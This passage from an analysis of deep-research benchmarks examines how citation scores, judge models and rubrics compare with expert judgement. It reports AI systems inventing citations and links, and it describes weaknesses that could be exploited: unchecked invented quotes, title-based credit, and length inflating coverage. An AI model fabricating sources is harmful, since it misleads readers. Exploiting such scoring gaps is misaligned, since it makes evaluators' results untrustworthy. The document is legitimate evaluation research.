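In ScholarQA-CS2, the research assistant itself supplies quotes from the papers it cites. The judge compares each claim with those quotes and gives it a score for citation recall:

- 1 if the citations fully support the claim and at least one has a supporting quote
- 0.5 if there is no supporting quote but the title of a cited paper suggests that it supports the claim
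- 0 otherwise

For citation precision, each citation gets 1 if its quote at least partly supports the claim, 0.5 if it has no quote but a suitable title, and 0 if it doesn't support the claim. Bragg and colleagues average these scores within each claim and then across claims.

An assistant that supplies no quotes, such as Perplexity, or that can't show a paper's text for copyright reasons, can therefore get at most half credit. Half credit is easy to earn, because the judge's instructions are to accept a title if the paper is "likely relevant" to the claim. A paper called "A survey of diversity in recommender systems" would probably pass as support for almost any claim about diversity metrics, including one the survey contradicts.

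Quotes are better evidence than titles, but the judge is not instructed to check that a quote appears in the paper, so an invented quote could get full credit.

### ResearchQA: a named paper

ResearchQA checks citations only through rubric items that name a paper, and has no separate citation score. One item from Yifei and colleagues requires an answer to cite a 2015 study by Kvaskoff and colleagues that links endometriosis with a higher risk of heart disease. An answer gets no credit for citing a different study with the same finding, even if that study is newer or larger.

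### DeepResearch Bench: the page behind the link

FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, has four steps:

1. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original paper, lists every statement in the report that has a link, together with the link.
2. If several statements give the same fact and the same link, the judge keeps only one.
3. Jina Reader, a service that converts web pages to plain text, fetches each page.
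4. The judge decides whether the page contains enough evidence for the statement.

Du and colleagues then calculate two scores. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs that the pages support, averaged over the tasks. Effective citations are the average number of supported pairs per task.

A report with no citations gets an accuracy of 0 for that task. Every other report has equal weight in the average, however many citations it contains. If one report has only one citation, which is correct, and another has 50 correct citations out of 100, the average accuracy is 75%, although only 51 of the 101 citations are correct.

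### One answer under all four rules

Suppose an answer makes four claims:

1. The first has a supporting citation with a quote.
2. The second has two citations with quotes. One fully supports the claim and the other is irrelevant.
3. The third has a supporting citation without a quote.
4. The fourth has no citation.

Assume also that ScholarQABench has a passage for every citation and that FACT can open every link.

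| Score | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQABench recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| ScholarQABench precision | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | No citations | 75% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 62.5% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 precision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No citations | 66.7% |
| FACT citation accuracy | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Ignored | 75% |

The ScholarQABench F1 score is also 75%, and FACT counts three effective citations.

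If the answer made 36 more claims without citations, ScholarQABench recall would fall from 75% to 7.5% (3 out of 40), while FACT accuracy would stay at 75%. High FACT accuracy means that the links in a report are reliable, but most of the report could still have no sources.

ScholarQA-CS2's precision of 66.7% leaves claim 4 out of the average. It would be 50% if an uncited claim counted as zero. Recall depends partly on where claim 4 appears, because the judge's instructions allow consecutive sentences to share citations. If claim 4 came straight after claim 3 and shared its citation, it could earn half credit and raise recall to 75%. The judge also skips general introductory sentences, so recall would be 83.3% if it treated claim 4 as one of those.

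ScholarQA-CS2 and FACT also score partial support differently. In ScholarQA-CS2, a quote that supports only half of a claim can earn full credit for precision but none for recall. FACT requires the cited page to provide sufficient evidence, so a half-supported claim would probably fail.

ResearchQA does not score the four claims themselves. If the rubric names the paper cited for claim 1, the answer can get 4 out of 4 on that item. If the rubric names a paper that the answer doesn't cite, the answer gets no marks for that item, even if its citations fully support every claim. The answer could even earn marks for the irrelevant citation in claim 2 if the rubric named that paper.

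### The maximum scores on ScholarQA-CS2

Citation recall and precision make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, so citation format limits the total. An answer with perfect content and a suitable paper for every claim, but no quotes, gets 50% on both citation scores:

(50 + 50 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 75

The same answer without any citations gets zero on both:

(0 + 0 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 50

An otherwise perfect answer therefore loses 25 points if it leaves out the quotes and another 25 if it leaves out the citations. An answer with neither would still score 50, which may seem generous, since You.com's research service scored only 55.0 in 2025.

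These limits also show how many points Perplexity may have lost by not supplying quotes. At most 50 of its 67.3 points came from relevance and coverage, so at least 17.3 came from citations, which could add no more than 25 without quotes. If Perplexity had supplied a convincing quote for every claim that the judge accepted because of a paper's title, its citation points would have doubled, for a total between 84.6 and 92.3. This estimate is optimistic, because some of those papers probably did not support the claims. Still, it suggests that missing quotes lowered Perplexity's score more than weak content did.

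### Citation scores from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, GPT-4o's citation F1 score without retrieval was below 1% on every multi-paper dataset in ScholarQABench.

| System | ScholarQA-CS | ScholarQA-Multi | ScholarQA-Bio | ScholarQA-Neuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar-GPT4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
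| OpenScholar-8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

GPT-4o invented 78 to 90% of its citations, which only partly explains its low scores. Most of its citations to real papers must also have failed the check, perhaps because the team could check them only against abstracts.

The answers with the best content did not have the best citations. Scientists preferred OpenScholar-GPT4o's answers to human ones on ScholarQA-Multi, but the much smaller OpenScholar-8B had a higher citation F1 on that dataset. PaperQA2 had a higher citation F1 than both on three of the four datasets, although its content scores were lower.

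In the more recent *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot test the research assistant SciWeave on 100 ScholarQABench questions. They report that GPT-5.2 invented 59% of the papers it cited and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%, while SciWeave invented none. This is weak evidence because it comes from SciWeave's makers. Rates that high would also be surprising for models that were searching the web, so they are probably a poor guide to how often a current research assistant invents papers.

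FACT gave much higher scores in 2025, but it leaves out uncited claims and was testing systems that could search.

| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7 | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4 | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0 | 40.8 |
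| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4 | 8.4 |

Gemini's reports had more than three times as many supported statements as Perplexity's, but also far more unsupported ones. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives roughly 137 cited statements per report for Gemini and 35 for Perplexity. About 25 of Gemini's were unsupported, compared with three or four of Perplexity's. Someone looking for leads might prefer Gemini's report, but someone who planned to rely on every statement would have much more to check.

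Sonar Reasoning Pro's 39.4% is harder to interpret. Its links may have been poor, or many of its reports may have had no links and scored zero.

Perplexity's deep research agent did not fully satisfy 89.3% of ResearchQA's citation items, but this figure overstates how poorly it cites. An answer of about 250 words has room for only a few papers, and the rubric may name just one of many suitable ones. In 21% of its answers, the agent cited the survey that the question came from. A reader might find that survey more useful than any single study it covers, but citing it would not satisfy an item that names one of those studies.

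The failures also had little effect on the agent's total, because citation items are so rare that many questions must have none at all.

### Dead links and blocked pages

Automatic checks have to distinguish bad citations from citations to pages that a program can't open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from the 2025 DeepResearch Bench reports. When a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

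| System | Dead links (%) | No archived copy (%) | Archived copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, so some of the links counted as invented may once have worked. Even so, the difference between Gemini and OpenAI is large. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, but the agents' average depends heavily on Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's rate of 3.5% was lower than the ordinary models' average of 4.8%.

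Most of OpenAI's dead links had an archived copy, so the agent had probably found real pages that later disappeared. An unchanged report can therefore lose citation accuracy if FACT checks it a year after the agent wrote it.

Paywalls and blocked pages make citations to scientific sources especially hard to check. In a second set of answers, from 32 academic and professional fields, websites refused 7 to 17% of the automatic requests, depending on the model. Most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the blocked links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. A checker that counted every blocked page as a bad citation would therefore penalise systems for citing journals.

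FACT can have the same problem. According to the notes in a public copy of the benchmark's code, Jina may fail to fetch some pages or may get different text from what the agent saw, so users should treat FACT results as a reference only. The notes also list about 165 effective citations per task for Gemini, compared with 111 in the paper. Because these numbers differ so much, it is safer to conclude that Gemini cited a great deal than to rely on either one.

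Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

### Working links that do not support the claim

A citation can be bad even if its link works. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports from 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a web-search test. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

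For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but only 48% of its claims were supported.

These figures are lower than most of the FACT scores from 2025, but that does not show that citations have become worse, because the models, questions, instructions and method of matching claims to links were all different. If a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph made three claims and ended with one link, and the page supported only the last claim, the other two would fail, even if the writer had meant the link only for the last.

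In the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which for a scientific paper is often little more than the abstract and the start of the introduction. It could therefore approve a paper just for being on the right subject, or reject one whose relevant section came later.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use the search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Link quality and relevance hardly changed. The researchers think the models had too much information to combine accurately. Another possible explanation is that longer research led to longer passages between citations, so the method assigned more claims to each link.

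Some citation errors arise when one agent rewrites another's work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses English questions from DeepResearch Bench to examine systems in which several "researcher" agents take notes and an "orchestrator" writes the report. In one example, a researcher cited a 1992 Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter, and the orchestrator kept the information but dropped the citation. In another, the orchestrator attributed information from a World Bank document to a different source.

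FACT would leave out a statement whose link had been removed, but a recall score would count the missing citation as an error. Replacing the cited source with a different one could lower FACT accuracy, unless the new source contained the same information.

### How reliable are the citation judges?

To test FACT's judge, Du and colleagues compared it with people on 100 statement-link pairs. The judge's decisions matched 96% of the human decisions that a page supported a statement and 92% of the decisions that it did not. Errors at those rates would have lowered Gemini's and Perplexity's accuracy by two or three percentage points without changing their order. The sample is small, though, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when Jina fetches the wrong text.

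Du and colleagues later chose GPT-5.5 as the official judge based on scores for whole reports, so that choice is not evidence about citation checking.

People also make mistakes when they check research reports. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time. Deciding whether a claim is true is harder than deciding whether one page supports it, so FACT's 100 human labels are probably more accurate than that, though still not a perfect standard.

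*SciCiteVal* (2026) is a larger test of scientific citations, with more than 1,000 citations, each paired with a passage from the full text of the cited paper. It labels 302 citations as incorrect and 430 as unrelated, while FACT would count both kinds as unsupported. The distinction is useful because a citation that misreports a relevant study can mislead a reader more easily than one that is obviously off the subject.

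### What none of the rules tests

None of the four benchmarks checks whether a source is sound. An answer can get full marks for citing a badly designed study if it reports the study accurately. FACT would also accept a company's press release as support for a claim about the company's product. Ten news articles that repeat the same press release could count as ten effective citations, even though they add no independent evidence.

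The benchmarks do not check whether a better source was available. Xu and colleagues argue in *CiteEval* that it is not enough to check whether the cited source supports the claim, and that an evaluator should also consider the question and the other material the system retrieved. For example, a system might find both a large review and a small early study but cite only the study. ScholarQABench and FACT would give it full credit if the study supported the claim. ResearchQA comes closest to rewarding citations of important papers, but only when its rubric names them.

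The current citation scores also don't measure whether an answer reports conflicting evidence. An answer can cite one trial in which a drug worked, leave out three in which it did not, and still get perfect citation scores. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict each other.

A genuine quote can still mislead, because papers often describe a view before arguing against it. A sentence from that description could seem to support a claim that the paper as a whole rejects. The ScholarQA-CS2 judge receives only the quote and would probably accept it as support. FACT's judge receives the text of the page, so it is more likely to detect the problem, provided that Jina can get past any paywall.

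## How well do the automatic scores match expert judgement?

Automatic scores indicate fairly well which systems give better answers on average, but they predict much less well which of two answers an expert would prefer. This is partly due to the judge models, but also because experts often disagree with one another.

The table shows pairwise agreement for three of the four benchmarks. The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies counted ties differently and compared different systems.

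| Benchmark | Experts with one another | Judge model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 84% | 74% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |

### Choosing between two answers

To test the ResearchQA judge, Yifei and colleagues had two retrieval systems answer questions from the benchmark. Experts saw the two answers side by side and could prefer either one, declare a tie or reject both. The most common choice became the label the judge had to match.

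GPT-4.1 mini matched the experts 71% of the time when it chose the better answer directly, and 74% when the team added its rubric scores. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, so the rubrics closed about a quarter of the gap. The rubrics helped in seven of the eight fields tested, and they helped a weaker judge, Prometheus, match Claude Sonnet 4 working without a rubric.

Du and colleagues tested RACE on the 50 Chinese tasks in DeepResearch Bench, using reports from four agents. They recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise, and three of them scored the reports for each task. Nobody worked on more than three tasks. The team also tried simpler versions of RACE and simply prompting the judge model to score reports directly.

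| Method | Pairwise agreement | Correlation over system averages | Average correlation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.9% | 0.989 | 0.40 |
| RACE | 71.3% | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% | 0.997 | 0.59 |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.6% | 0.972 | 0.57 |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% | 0.987 | 0.58 |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.6% | 0.975 | 0.58 |

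The reference report had the largest effect on pairwise agreement with the experts. The weights had almost no effect, since removing all of them changed agreement by the equivalent of two comparisons out of 900. Each task has four reports, which form six pairs, so three experts on 50 tasks give 900 comparisons.

The last column leaves out 13 tasks on which the experts' scores showed no consistency. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing whether the judge follows a consensus, but the experts had no consensus on a quarter of the tasks in the study. The study also included none of the 50 English tasks.

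RACE agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another, which can happen when individual experts make mistakes. If one report in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time, two experts will both be right on 64% of pairs and both be wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. A perfect judge would agree with a single expert on 80%. On these assumptions, a judge with 71% agreement picks the better report about 86% of the time, slightly more often than one expert does. However, if the experts disagree because they want different things from a report, there may be no single better report in a pair.

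*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a later study of the same benchmark, reported a much higher figure from an easier test. Five people with research experience reviewed 254 of the judge's scores on individual criteria and called them reasonable 97.5% of the time. They could see each score and the judge's explanation before deciding, so they might have accepted some scores that they would not have given independently.

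### Why averages agree better than single answers

A correlation over system averages can be misleading. The plain prompt had a nearly perfect correlation of 0.989 but matched the experts on only 59% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

This can happen because errors on individual answers cancel out in an average. In the example below, an expert and a judge each score three systems out of 10 on three questions. Each cell shows the expert's score, then the judge's.

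| Question | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8 | 7, 9 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 9 | 7, 7 | 6, 5 |
| 3 | 7, 7 | 4, 5 | 6, 8 |
| Average | 7, 8 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 |

The judge's average for each system is exactly one point higher than the expert's, so the correlation across systems is 1. But when two answers to the same question are compared, the judge and the expert give the same one the higher score in only five of nine pairs (56%). On question 2, the judge gives its highest score to the answer that the expert scored lowest.

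DeepResearch Bench averaged over 50 tasks rather than three, which removes far more of this noise. It also compared only four agents, and Gemini and OpenAI scored well above Perplexity and Grok. Almost any method that could separate these two pairs would have had a high correlation.

A company choosing a research assistant for thousands of questions can therefore put some trust in average scores, but the automatic judge that produces them is likely to make many more mistakes when deciding whether a single report is good enough.

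### Consistent judges that experts disagree with

Bragg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between two Gemini judges on ScholarQA-CS2, also calculated over system averages. The comparison involved no people, so it cannot show whether experts would agree with either judge.

The 2026 version of the AstaBench paper adds a human study. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, another paper from Ai2, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed one. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank three reports at a time by overall quality. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, and two experts did each one. The reports came from six systems and answered 200 questions.

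The study measures correlation with a version of Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means the judge puts as many pairs in the wrong order as in the right one.

The benchmark's scores correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.40 across systems and 0.25 on single questions. When Hwang and colleagues counted only the comparisons on which the experts agreed, the correlations rose to 0.60 and 0.36.

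| System | Experts' ranking | ScholarQA-CS2 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller model trained by Ai2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The benchmark's and the experts' rankings order four of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those four pairs include Elicit. Without Elicit, the correlation across systems rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The team had put all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote them, and suspects that this made Elicit's harder to read. Elicit's high benchmark score in 2025 may therefore be fair, but these experts' rankings do not support it. They do support Scholar QA's first place, which is reassuring because Ai2 built both that system and the benchmark.

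Changing the judge made little difference to agreement with the experts. Hwang and colleagues rescored the reports with six judge models or settings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each agreed with the experts on only 51 to 57% of pairs. Yet the judges' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that their scores are right.

### How ties and similar systems change the figures

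Experts in this study agreed 55.0% of the time, much less than the 84% for ResearchQA, but they could also call a tie. An expert who called a tie was counted as disagreeing with one who slightly preferred one report. With three possible answers, random guessing would match an expert only a third of the time, rather than half.

Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit when only one expert calls a tie would raise the figure to 82.9%. That cannot be right, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Still, many of the disagreements were probably mild.

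The choice of systems matters at least as much. The team recalculated both kinds of agreement for smaller groups of systems.

| Systems compared | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA and Perplexity (first and last) | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Scholar QA, OpenAI and Perplexity | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Scholar QA and Ai2's smaller model (first and second) | 55.3% | 43.4% |

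The same judge agrees with experts on 43% to 84% of pairs, depending on how different the systems are. A developer could therefore report high agreement by including one very weak system in the test.

On leaderboards, the interesting comparisons are usually between the top few systems, which are also the hardest for both automatic judges and experts to separate. A validation study that mixes strong and weak systems therefore provides little evidence about whether the first-place system is better than the second.

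### Coverage, relevance and citations

An automatic judge might do better at scoring one quality at a time. In the ResearchQA study, experts also rated, from 0 to 4, how fully each answer covered each rubric item. GPT-4.1 mini's scores correlated with theirs at 0.63, and the averages differed by only 0.11 points.

However, the judge rated 26.0% of items as completely covered, while the experts rated only 12.3% that way. Since the averages were so close, the judge must have scored other items lower than the experts did. Average coverage is therefore more trustworthy than the share of items that a system covers completely. The judge rated about half of the ResearchQA items as completely covered by Perplexity's deep research agent, and experts would probably have given that rating to far fewer.

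The evidence for the automatic grades in ScholarQA-Multi is weaker. Asai and colleagues compared Prometheus's grades with experts' grades for answers from two OpenScholar systems, and found that they matched on a 1-to-5 scale about half the time. The correlations ranged from 0.34 for the organisation of OpenScholar-8B's answers to −0.20 for their relevance, where Prometheus tended to give higher grades to the answers that experts graded lower.

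Those correlations understate how well Prometheus agreed with the experts. Most of its errors were between neighbouring grades, such as 4 and 5, and correlations tend to be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, because the grades vary so little. Its average grades were also within about 0.2 points of the experts' averages, and Asai and colleagues report that Prometheus and the experts ranked the models in the same order. Even so, a single relevance grade from Prometheus seems to be of very little use.

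On ScholarQA-CS2, Hwang and colleagues asked four experts to assess relevance, coverage and citations separately for 20 questions near their own fields. The benchmark's coverage score predicted which report the experts preferred in only 25% of pairs, worse than random guessing, but it matched their ratings of coverage in 58%. The score therefore measures something experts recognise as coverage, though they didn't choose reports mainly on that basis. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

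The benchmark's overall score matched experts' preferences in 57% of pairs when they judged answers to questions they had written about their own research topics, compared with 65% otherwise. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge model resembles a researcher from a neighbouring area more than a specialist. That is plausible, but there were only 60 pairs in one group and 75 in the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

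#### A lenient citation judge

The most worrying result comes from a follow-up study in which 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked 80 claims from ScholarQA-CS2 reports against the quotes cited as evidence. They agreed with the automatic judge 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported it. FACT's judge matched more than 90% of human decisions, but that was in a study that used different claims and showed the judge web pages instead of quotes.

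In 85% of the disagreements about whether a claim was fully supported, the judge rated it as supported and the researcher did not. Going by the researchers' ratings, the judge wrongly accepted about 26% of all claims and wrongly rejected about 5%, so its estimate of the share of supported claims was about 22 points too high.

If the same were true of the whole benchmark, citation recall would inflate a typical final score by five or six points. The ranking would not change much if the judge were equally lenient with every system, but a citation recall of 90% would not mean that a specialist would accept 90% of the claims.

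#### Fewer levels of partial credit

Giving judges a simpler scale might improve their scoring. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark for professional research reports, compared three judge models with human-reviewed labels for 3,695 decisions on rubric items. The judges originally chose from three levels, but all three judges matched the human labels better when the team counted each item as either satisfied or not.

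Two categories are always easier to agree on than three, so the higher agreement does not prove that the simpler scores are more informative. With only two categories, an answer that nearly satisfies an item gets the same zero as one that ignores it. The result still suggests caution about the five levels in ResearchQA, because the judge and the experts disagreed so much about what counts as complete.

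### Would another expert write the same rubric?

Even a perfect judge would give different scores with a different rubric. To measure this effect in ScholarQA-CS, Asai and colleagues had both annotators write rubrics for the same 10 questions. The judge scored the answers of four AI systems twice, once with each annotator's rubric. For each question, the team calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

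The average correlation was 0.79 for the full score and 0.60 for the rubric part alone. The full-score correlation is higher because 40% of that score comes from general criteria, such as length and citations, which were the same both times. The rubric correlation is the better measure of how far the annotators agreed about content. A correlation of 0.60 is respectable for such an open task, but it is low enough that a different annotator could easily change which answer wins.

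Each correlation in the test also used only four answers, so one unusual answer could have changed it a great deal. Nobody compared the scores with experts' opinions of the answers, so the test shows only that two rubrics lead to fairly similar results.

Hwang and colleagues later asked experts which of three rubrics was best for a question. One came from the ScholarQA-CS annotators, one from a language model following the DeepResearch Bench method, and one from the pooling method in ScholarQA-CS2. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the language model's 40% and the annotators' 28%.

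This supports the decision to replace the older rubrics. However, the experts were told to look for coverage of important content and comprehensiveness, which would favour a longer list. They did not test whether the pooled rubrics produce scores closer to their own preferences.

### Do newer judges agree with experts more?

Most of these studies used judge models that were old by late 2026. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several judge models scored 72 AI-generated research ideas for qualities such as novelty and soundness. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). Stronger models agreed more closely with the experts, and the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43.

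Soundness was the hardest quality for everyone to judge, and the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Judging a short research idea also differs from judging a cited literature survey, where the judge has to notice what is missing.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, the current DeepResearch Bench judge, on texts closer to research reports. Fifty people with advanced training in computer science or AI compared 10 pairs of reports that AI systems had written about their own research projects. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, although with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80%. Experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority of experts on eight of the 10 pairs.

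Better instructions, like better models, may bring automatic scores closer to expert judgement. In *DEER* (2025), specialists rated 45 reports on their own subjects, and five judge models scored the same reports. The judges agreed most closely with the specialists when they were given task-specific guidance that pointed out things a non-expert might overlook. Detailed rubrics alone did not make the judges more consistent. Their reliability (where 1 is perfect) was 0.46 when they gave a simple overall score and 0.33 when they used detailed rubrics. Averaging the scores of all five judges gave much steadier results than relying on one.

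Developers can also tune a judge to score like a particular group of experts. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) rewrote its judge's instructions until the scores were close to those of three experts on 120 reports. It then generated three new reports for each of the same 120 questions, and the judge ranked them in exactly the same order as the experts 61% of the time. That is well above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing if there were no ties. But because the judge had been tuned on these questions, it may do less well on new ones.

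*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which tests how well systems write a research synthesis, collected more than 300 judgements from 11 computer science PhD students. On organisation, the students and the automatic judge seldom preferred opposite reports outright. This fits the other studies, where many disagreements are over small differences.

It is still unclear how much a stronger judge would improve the benchmarks. Agreement rose steadily with model strength in *InsightPro*, but hardly changed across the judges that Hwang and colleagues tried. Those judges were all fairly capable models, and the experts they were compared with agreed with one another only 55% of the time. If experts disagree mainly because they value different things, even a better model cannot give a single score that matches all their judgements.

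## Can a system score higher without giving a better answer?

Yes, a developer can raise a system's score by letting it write longer answers or training it against a rubric, but researchers may not prefer the new answers. Other possible advantages, such as finding the survey a question was drawn from or having the same developer as the judge model, seem to matter less or are still hard to measure.

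### How length raises coverage

An extra paragraph can satisfy another rubric item, and the coverage score has no penalty for length. ResearchQA therefore includes an instruction to write about 250 words. To test its effect, Yifei and colleagues removed it for seven systems on 225 questions, three from each field.

| System | Words, with limit | Words, without | Coverage, with limit (%) | Coverage, without (%) |
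|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 267 | 1,431 | 76.2 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 268 | 595 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | 330 | 483 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 269 | 241 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain | 220 | 177 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4.1, retrieval | 264 | 246 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retrieval | 239 | 300 | 63.6 | 62.8 |

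On ResearchQA, Perplexity's agent gained 9.1 points when it wrote answers more than five times as long. That gain is larger than the gap between first and sixth place in the main results, so two ResearchQA scores are comparable only if both systems had the same word limit.

Some of this credit for longer answers may be justified. Experts considered most of the rubric items worth including, and Perplexity's long answers covered 38% of what its short ones missed. Yifei and colleagues conclude that the agents can convey more helpful information by writing at length, but that their answers become less concise and focused.

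The extra words also added much less coverage than the original ones. Perplexity's agent covered 76% of the rubric in 267 words, and another 1,164 words added 9 points. Coverage levelled off at about 2,000 words. At a normal reading speed, the 1,431-word answer takes about six minutes to read instead of one, and the coverage score doesn't account for the extra time. A student starting a literature review might gladly spend that time, while someone who wanted a quick overview might not.

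Longer answers do not always score higher. In the main test, OpenScholar-8B with feedback exceeded the word limit, averaging 789 words, and covered 58.7% of the rubric. Perplexity's agent covered 75.3% in about a third as many words.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ScholarQA-CS2 that fit the same pattern. WebThinker, an open research agent, covered 36.7% of the rubrics in its default mode and 91.2% in its report mode, where its answers were almost 50 times as long. But OpenAI Deep Research covered 91.5% with answers more than three times as long as those of DR Tulu, the agent that Shao and colleagues trained, which covered 92.4%.

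ScholarQA-CS2 scores relevance because, according to Hwang and colleagues, deep research systems went off topic more often than they made things up. In practice, the penalty for going off topic is small. In Shao and colleagues' breakdown, 17 of the 18 systems scored between 89% and 99% for relevance, and a difference of that size changes the final score by less than 2.5 points.

#### Do experts and judge models prefer longer answers?

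Experts may also reward length. In the ScholarQABench study, answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). The 2024 preprint gives a lower average for the human answers, about 290 words. The extra length made it easier to provide the coverage that the scientists valued.

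The longer answers may have been more useful, but the study can't separate length from quality because the answers differed in both. A fairer test would ask OpenScholar for 424 words, or give the human writers the time and space to write 1,400.

Judge models seem to favour length only slightly more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer response 2.8 percentage points more often than human judges did. In *Caesar* (2026), which introduces a web research agent, longer answers tended to score higher across all the agents tested (a correlation of 0.47), but among the deep research agents alone the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Length may therefore separate deep research agents from simpler systems but be only weakly related to how the deep research agents rank against each other.

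### Finding the survey behind the question

Most ResearchQA rubric items come from a published survey, so a system that finds the right survey has something close to an answer key. Yifei and colleagues blocked these surveys in their own retrieval systems but could not do so for many of the commercial agents. For those agents, they checked whether each answer's references included the survey's title.

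| System | Answers that cite the survey (%) | Coverage when it does not (%) | Coverage when it does (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | 30 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 28 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 21 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google Search | 2 | 66.9 | 68.5 |

Thirteen systems cited a source survey at least once. Eight of them had higher coverage in the answers that cited one, and the other five had lower coverage, with an average gain of about 1.1 points.

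This is fairly reassuring, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the answers with and without the survey are to different questions. If agents rely on surveys more when a question is hard, the comparison would understate the advantage. The check also misses any survey that an agent read without citing, or that was in its language model's training data. A better test would give the same agent the same questions twice and block the surveys the second time.

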